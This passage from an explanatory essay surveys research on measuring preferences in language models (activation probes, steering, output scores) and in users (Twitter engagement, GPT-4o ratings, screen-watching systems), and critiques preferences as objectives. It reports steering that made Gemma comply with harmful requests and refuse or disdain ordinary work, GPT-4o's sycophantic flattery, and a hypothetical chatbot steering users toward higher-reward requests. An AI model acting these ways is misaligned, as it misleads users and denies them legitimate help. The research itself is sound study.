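Keeping the task the same and changing the preference is a more informative test. When the researchers told a model "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese closely tracked the model's choices. They also gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by something, such as talks on AI. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the same subject, so a probe that only detected a subject shared with the task couldn't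 have produced this result.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the direction affects Gemma's choices or only predicts them, Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks, added the direction to the activations for one task's tokens, and subtracted it from those for the other. Over 150 pairs, the probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they subtracted the direction to about 99% when they added it. The effect held even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

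The range from 1% to 99% comes from changing the activations for the two tasks in opposite directions. Changing them for only one task had about half the effect. For pairs of harmless tasks, most of that effect came from making a task less attractive, perhaps because Gemma already rated harmless tasks highly.

The method failed on Qwen. In a trial with only ten pairs, changes of similar strength moved Qwen's choices by at most about 6 percentage points, and changes up to 40 times as strong moved them by at most 17. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but a direction that predicts preferences accurately does not necessarily control choices. Qwen may also be harder to influence this way because it uses only part of its network for each token.

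Erasing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, and erasing random directions changed more choices than that. Gemma therefore doesn't need the direction to choose, probably because the information it uses is spread over many directions.

The direction may also represent more than preference. The probe's scores separated true statements from false ones. Adding the direction throughout a text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests. The direction could represent general approval, or willingness to go along with the user. But such willingness doesn't explain why Gemma sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it when the direction was added.

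### Whose preference is it?

A chatbot is trained to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it play another character, or persona. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt for an "evil" persona that enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and added a compliant reply to every request.

The harmless versions scored 4.5 points higher on average with the default assistant, but the harmful versions scored 1.2 points higher with the evil persona, even though the researchers had fitted the probe only to the assistant's choices. The text encoder's probe still gave the harmless versions higher scores, though its gap shrank from 3.2 to 1.0. The reversal in Gemma suggests that it uses some of the same activity to represent a task as good, whichever character it is playing. The reversal was clear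 only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse.

Gemma's preferences depend on which persona it is playing. A company that measures the default assistant's preferences and then gives the model a new character has not measured the new character's preferences. Some people think that a single agent with its own preferences underlies all the characters. If the assistant were that agent, a probe's errors on other personas should lean towards the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mainly towards the persona the probe was fitted to, and no more towards the assistant than towards several others. This is evidence against the assistant being the underlying agent, but weaker evidence against an underlying agent whose preferences nobody has measured.

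A probe fitted on one persona only partly predicts another persona's preferences. The assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. This is weak, but better than assuming that the evil persona shares the assistant's preferences, since the two personas' utilities had a correlation of -0.15. Across all pairs of seven personas, the average correlation was about 0.44. In pairs without the assistant, the probe's scores matched the preferences of the persona used for fitting (0.67) better than those of the persona being played (0.43). Fitting on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

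The assistant's direction transferred to the other six personas better for controlling choices than for predicting them. Adding and subtracting it moved their choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

All these personas came from prompts. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen itself to be a sadist, the assistant's probe failed, with a correlation of -0.10. But in a smaller Llama model with characters trained into it, the ordinary model's probe did better than assuming each character shared the ordinary model's preferences. A developer who retrains a model therefore can't rely on an old probe without retesting it.

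Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, raise a different doubt about whose attitude such signals represent. They had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The models then processed the same text again while the researchers added a direction associated with good or bad feelings to the activations for one zone. They turned this off and asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of seven models, the positive direction made that zone more likely to be the answer, although not a word of the text had changed. (Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions.)

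The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and also when the model predicted what a third person, who had been to neither zone, would choose. The models seem to have stored something like "this is a good place", which could inform anyone's choice, rather than a record of having liked it themselves.

### Utility from output probabilities

Researchers can also read numbers from the last step of the model's calculation. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The probability of writing a token is proportional to

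exp(score / temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that makes the output more or less random. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B" and the temperature is 1, this is the logistic formula for choosing between tea and coffee, with scores in place of utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore treat the difference between two scores as a utility gap.

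A single observed choice would show only that the model picked A this time. The model's scores for A and B show how close it came to picking B, so researchers don't have to ask the same question repeatedly. They also don't have to assume the shape of the noise, as they do with people, because the model's sampling rule fixes it. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly in seven open models. For five closed models, including GPT-4o, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

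The match with the logistic formula follows from algebra, however, so it holds for any question. If option A is "Paris is in France" and option B is "Paris is in Spain", the gap between the scores reflects knowledge, not preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the gaps behave like utilities when models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All 12 models favoured an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings were rarely circular.

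The sizes of the gaps were less reliable than the rankings. When A and B were the same investment, the gap should have been zero, but nine models gave one letter at least 95% of the probability on average. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question in both orders. Suppose A leads by 3 when it stands for a bond fund and by 1 when it stands for a share fund. The letter A must then add 2 to the lead in both cases, so the bond fund leads by 1 after the correction.

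A third investment that was worse than the other two also changed the difference in utility between them, even after a correction for position. It shouldn't have affected that difference. For Gemma 4, the average result on this test is what a shift of about 2.7 would produce, which is enough to turn even odds into 15 to 1.

The estimates of attitudes to risk have a similar weakness. Buchanan and Foster assume that an investment's utility is

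expected return - β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where the standard deviation measures how much the return varies and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B it was 0.003, and for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B it was 0.011. Offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% or an 8% return with one of 25%, Qwen should take the second and Ministral the first. But two rewordings of the prompt lowered Ministral's estimate to about 0.004, at which it should take the second as well.

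The method can recover a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster trained a Llama model to have a β of 0.0045, and they estimated 0.0046 from new questions. So the unstable results probably reflect how the models respond to the questions. All the main estimates come from answers given without reasoning. When four of the models reasoned first, their bias towards one position grew.

Reading the scores still requires a menu, because the score for "A" is informative about an investment only if the prompt assigns that letter to it. Scores from different menus can't be compared, because adding a constant to every score in a menu leaves the probabilities unchanged. A probe can score a task that appears alone, but fitting the probe requires menus.

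### Probes and brain scans

Smith and colleagues used brain scans and choices between snacks to study people in much the same way as Gilg and colleagues studied models. But each scanner measurement covered a great many brain cells, and they had only 50 pairs of snacks for each person. With an open model, a researcher can record every activation exactly and collect data on thousands of tasks. Outsiders don't have access to a closed model's activations.

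The scans predicted 61% of choices, a figure that can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.87. Another experiment allows a closer comparison. Ren and colleagues, whose work Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. In 12 open models, probes predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that these utilities are not merely an artefact of the text. But any regular pattern in a model's answers must come from its internal activity, so finding the pattern there doesn't show what it is. Williams argues that such tests don't distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments and role-play.

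Researchers can also change a model's activations much more precisely than Berridge and Valenstein could change a rat's brain activity with electrodes. Gilg and colleagues copied activations from the end of one choice prompt into another that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. In one set of tests, this reversed the choice 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed the choice 31% of the time, so they partly encoded something like "take the second one". A brain scan alone couldn't have separated the preferred task from its position in this way.

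Like a model fitted to brain scans, a probe fitted to choices can learn the mistakes in those choices. It can't learn a bias towards the first option, though, because it scores each task alone and the tasks in each choice were presented in random order.

Berg and Kaiser computed their direction as the difference between a model's activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief and its activations for passages about states such as distress and dread. Because they did not fit the direction to choices, they could test it against the choices between zones, much as Berridge's group could compare a rat's lip-licking with what it did to get food. But another language model wrote the passages, and the direction may represent how pleasant a text sounds.

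## Measured preferences as objectives for AI systems

If Berg and Kaiser's direction represents only how pleasant a text sounds, a researcher who interprets it as a sign of feeling will publish a mistaken conclusion, and a developer who trains a model to score highly on it will get a model that writes pleasant-sounding text.

Errors in a measure matter more once a system optimises the measure, because the highest scores often go to the cases with the largest errors. Suppose that of every 100 people who see post A, 60 click on it but only 20 say on reflection that it was worth seeing, while of every 100 who see post B, 40 click and 70 say it was worth seeing. An analyst relying on clicks would wrongly report that people prefer A, but a system trained on clicks would show A to everyone. Compared with showing everyone B, this would produce 20 more clicks per 100 people, but 50 fewer people would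 say the post was worth seeing.

Purely random errors do less harm. Suppose a post's score is its true utility plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 posts scores about 2.2 on average, and the best-scoring of 100 about 3.5. On average, half of each score is error. A system with more posts to choose from therefore overestimates its pick by more, but it still finds a better post, with a utility of about 1.8 instead of 1.1. Clicks are more dangerous if the posts that people regret attract extra clicks. When that effect is strong enough, higher-scoring posts tend to have lower utility, and searching through more posts makes the result worse.

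### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained. But as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal doesn't determine which post to show a particular person next. The companies need a stand-in for it that they can measure. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, sharing it, or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

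In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

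The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues gives the differences in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Question | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Does the reader want tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Does the reader want tweets like this? (political tweets) | -0.18 |
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 |
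| How partisan is the tweet? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Does it express hostility to the other side? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| How does the reader feel about the other side afterwards? (political tweets) | -0.17 |

The engagement ranking did slightly better than the most recent tweets overall, and worse only on politics. Posts A and B exaggerate the conflict between clicks and considered wishes. But chronological order ignores users' preferences, so a system that personalises every feed should beat it easily. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

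Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less often hostile than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a good deal without this side effect. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so its results might differ. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covers only one moment, so it can't show how writers change what they post once a ranking rewards anger.

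A later study of X (formerly Twitter) suggests where some of the error comes from. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express the values they held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted tended slightly towards values they held less strongly (-0.15).

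People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts of the same kind and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this loop causally, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people. But treating a reply as a preference for the post is a familiar mistake, because someone who replies has only chosen replying over staying silent and hasn't compared the post with a better one.

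### User ratings and GPT-4o

Asking users for a rating doesn't remove the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models by having them write responses to a prompt, rating the responses, and making the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes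 the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer, but training on a weighted average of the two favours the flattering one once user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

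OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. That test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval should do well on those. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

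This is all OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of these other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it won't help with flattery they continue to enjoy.

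### Systems that watch

Clicks and ratings cover only what people do inside one product. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can observe everything on a person's screen. An AI model turns screenshots into statements about the person, such as that he needs a suit for a friend's wedding, and gives each statement a confidence level. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. For example, if it has recorded that someone looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and he then sends some to a colleague during a meeting, it may infer that the recipes regularly distract him.

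In one test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements about them. They marked 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. In another test, five people let it watch their screens for five days and marked 79% as accurate. Many of the statements were plain facts, such as where someone worked, so these figures don't show how well the system infers preferences.

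Shaikh and colleagues also describe the confidence levels as well calibrated, but they scored only slightly better than a constant confidence in one test and worse in the other. The paper uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 on the emails and 0.28 on the screens. Giving every statement about the emails a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, and giving every statement about the screens a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an assistant that acts without asking.

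A system that records only what people do may help them do more of it. A student who hands her homework to a chatbot may want to learn the subject but have too many other commitments. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer such motives. It starts with observations from one day and groups those that conflict or form a pattern. It proposes a motive for each group, then groups motives from different days in the same way. One observation can belong to several groups, since agreeing to extra work, for instance, might be a sign of overcommitment or a way of putting off something harder.

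Nine people rated statements from this system and from Shaikh and colleagues' system on a scale from -3 to 3. They rated this system's inferred motives much higher for revealing who they were (1.17 against -0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though the accuracy difference could be due to chance in so small a test. Another 12 people judged actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on inferred motives met their underlying needs better than actions based only on the task (4.6 against 3.8 out of 7), and the two were equally useful in the short term.

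In both studies, the people being observed judged the results. They are the obvious judges, but people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of their own character. One participant in the email test thought people should use the system instead of asking for zodiac signs. Mixing in statements about someone else's life would show how much of the participants' agreement comes from this tendency to accept such descriptions.

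### Consent and what the screen leaves out

Participants agreed to the recording, but an inbox also contains messages from people who didn't. Participants flagged seven of 180 statements based on emails as violations of their privacy. One was surprised that the system named their friends. In the screen test, the system had treated a participant's conversations with other people about sensitive topics as permission to store inferences about those topics. Two participants sometimes forgot that the system was running. People who forget about the recording probably behave more naturally, which improves the evidence, but their consent then depends on a decision they are no longer thinking about.

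A participant told Shaikh and colleagues that he or she would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher. The researchers ran the models on their own secure servers and recommend keeping such a system on the user's computer or private infrastructure. An advertiser could use the system's statements about people to persuade them. A stranger can also change those statements by sending an email, and in one case the system took a phishing message as evidence of the recipient's interests.

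Screens also leave out a lot. Participants mentioned what they did on their phones and away from any device. One woman thought the inferred motives misrepresented her because the system had observed her only during spring break. A preference that someone's surroundings already satisfy, like Alice's wish to keep her vase, may never appear on a screen.

Even with a complete record, the system would still have to decide which behaviour counts as a problem. It told one man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and implied that this was bad for him. He agreed that there was a tension but did not agree that he should cook less.

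### Staying uncertain about the objective

The systems in the Twitter and GPT-4o cases treated a measurement as the goal. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an AI system act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The system starts with a range of possible reward functions and treats the person's actions as evidence about which one is correct. Its goal is to maximize her reward, and it uses her clicks only as evidence that she may want certain posts.

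Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system is considering filling a woman's feed with posts like A. From her clicks, it calculates a 70% chance that she would be glad, which is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she would regret it, which is worth -10. Leaving the feed alone is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-10) = 4

If the system asks her first and she answers correctly, it goes ahead only when she would be glad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking is worth it unless the interruption lowers that value by more than 3. By the same logic, the system has a reason to let her stop it, because her objection is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

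This reason weakens as the system becomes more confident. If the chance that she would be glad were 98%, asking would add only 0.2. Asking less is sensible if the confidence is justified, but a system whose range of reward functions leaves out the true one can become confident in a wrong one, and it will then stop asking. An assistance game also rests on normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

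Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to an objective that someone has written down. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list it among the extensions of the noisy model of choice. The designer chooses a written reward, and is more likely to choose one that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. If r is her true reward, the probability that she writes w is proportional to

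exp(β · value, according to r, of the behaviour that w produces in those situations)

The written reward is therefore good evidence about those situations and poor evidence about others. Suppose the designer of the coffee-fetching robot gives it -1 for each minute of travel and 10 for delivering a cup, and tests it in a finished building. She then sends it to a building where workers have just poured a concrete floor. Crossing the wet concrete takes two minutes and going around it takes five. Read literally, the written reward gives 8 for crossing and 5 for going around, so the robot should cross.

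But there was no wet concrete in the test building, so the designer would have written the same reward whether she didn't mind footprints in concrete or counted them as a loss of 20. If the robot gives the second possibility probability p, crossing is worth 8 - 20p, and going round is better whenever p is above 15%. However, a robot this cautious may avoid a new carpet that nobody minds it crossing. The robot must also recognise that the designer hadn't considered the concrete.

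### When asking beats watching

In the example of the woman's feed, she always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly 20% of the time, the expected value of asking falls from 7 to 5. That is still 1 more than the expected value of acting at once, but an interruption that reduces that value by 1 would cancel the gain. Asking therefore works best when the system is unsure, a mistake would be harmful, and the person can answer reliably.

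According to research that Zhao and colleagues cite, asking people about their preferences has worked particularly well where a system couldn't reliably infer them. One participant in the screen test also wanted the system to ask when its confidence was low, and would have been happier with a suggestion about PowerPoint if the system had first asked how familiar they were with the program. Asking is also better when all the recorded behaviour fits several explanations. For example, someone who has only ever taken the left road to the park can say whether she likes the road or the park.

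Watching is better for details that people don't notice or would find tedious to list, such as the tone they use with different colleagues. Zhao and colleagues note that people often struggle to explain their own motives, even when asked. A system can also watch first and then ask about a specific guess. "Do you want more time for cooking?" is easier to answer than "What do you want from life?", though a leading question may introduce error.

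Someone should have asked the man with pneumonia before he lost the capacity to answer. His screen would probably have shown little about antibiotics, because few people have a reason to look up whether they would want them if they had severe dementia.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't be enough, because preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. Their case can be put in five steps:

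1. People don't begin with a complete ranking of outcomes. They form preferences from their values and reasons, and some options remain impossible for them to compare.
2. The preferences they form depend on the context, change over time, and respond to other people and to social norms.
3. An AI system that helps someone with many tasks over many years will therefore meet preferences that conflict, and needs a standard for deciding what to do about them.
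4. Preferences can't supply this standard, since they may be harmful to others or the product of an addictive or oppressive environment.
5. So developers should align a system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should have a say in these standards.

The third step is hardest to avoid when the system can influence what people want. Suppose a chatbot receives a reward of 9 for a typical poem and 5 for a typical tax return, and tries to maximise its total reward. It can then raise its total by steering its user towards asking for poems. Letting the reward depend on the user's request doesn't remove this incentive, because the system still adds up rewards across requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within a given series of requests and have no preference between one series and another, but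 they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

They also think developers misdescribe their own methods. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful. A vegetarian can give a lamb recipe a high rating without wanting any lamb, so her rating is evidence about what makes a good answer rather than about what she wants. Adding up such ratings can also go wrong. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on the majority's judgments will produce it.

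Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as objectives in some cases. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh quality against price, and a single utility function describes their preferences well enough. Some preferences change because the person learns something. A system can then aim for what the person would want if better informed, as it should with someone who leaves the apple because she thinks it is wax.

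One can reply that most of these objections concern bad measures of preference. A preference in Hausman's sense already reflects a person's values and her duties to others. If her clicks conflict with her values, they measure her preferences poorly, and the remedy is a better measure. Standards are hard to measure too, because a developer has to ask people which ones they would accept, and their answers will depend on the wording and on who takes part. A good assistant must also still learn each user's preferences, such as whether he wants an aisle seat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, but treat it as separate from learning how to help.

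This reply answers the complaint about clicks and ratings, but not the one about preferences that change or don't exist. Suppose a woman can't rank two careers but would come to prefer whichever she took up. Even a perfect measurement would find no preference between them now, and the preference it found later would depend on which she took up. An assistant has to do something when she asks for advice, and neither later preference can justify pushing her towards the career that would produce it. It could follow a standard of good assistance, which is to inform her and leave the decision to her. She may well endorse that standard, which would be a reason to follow it, but it doesn't rank the careers.

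### What developers use in 2026

In 2026, developers still rely heavily on measured preferences. In April, Zhao and colleagues described clicks, viewing time and likes as the usual objectives of recommendation systems. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms also predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use these predictions to rank it. But engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks.

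*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls preference optimisation a dominant approach for language models. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, often with the logistic formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. With either method, the data reflect the raters' views when they compared the answers, and don't update as users and the world change.

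Developers combine these data with written standards. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and then trains on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Using written standards is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, although they want the people affected to help set the standards. A written standard has little effect if nothing in training or testing enforces it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the company did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release.
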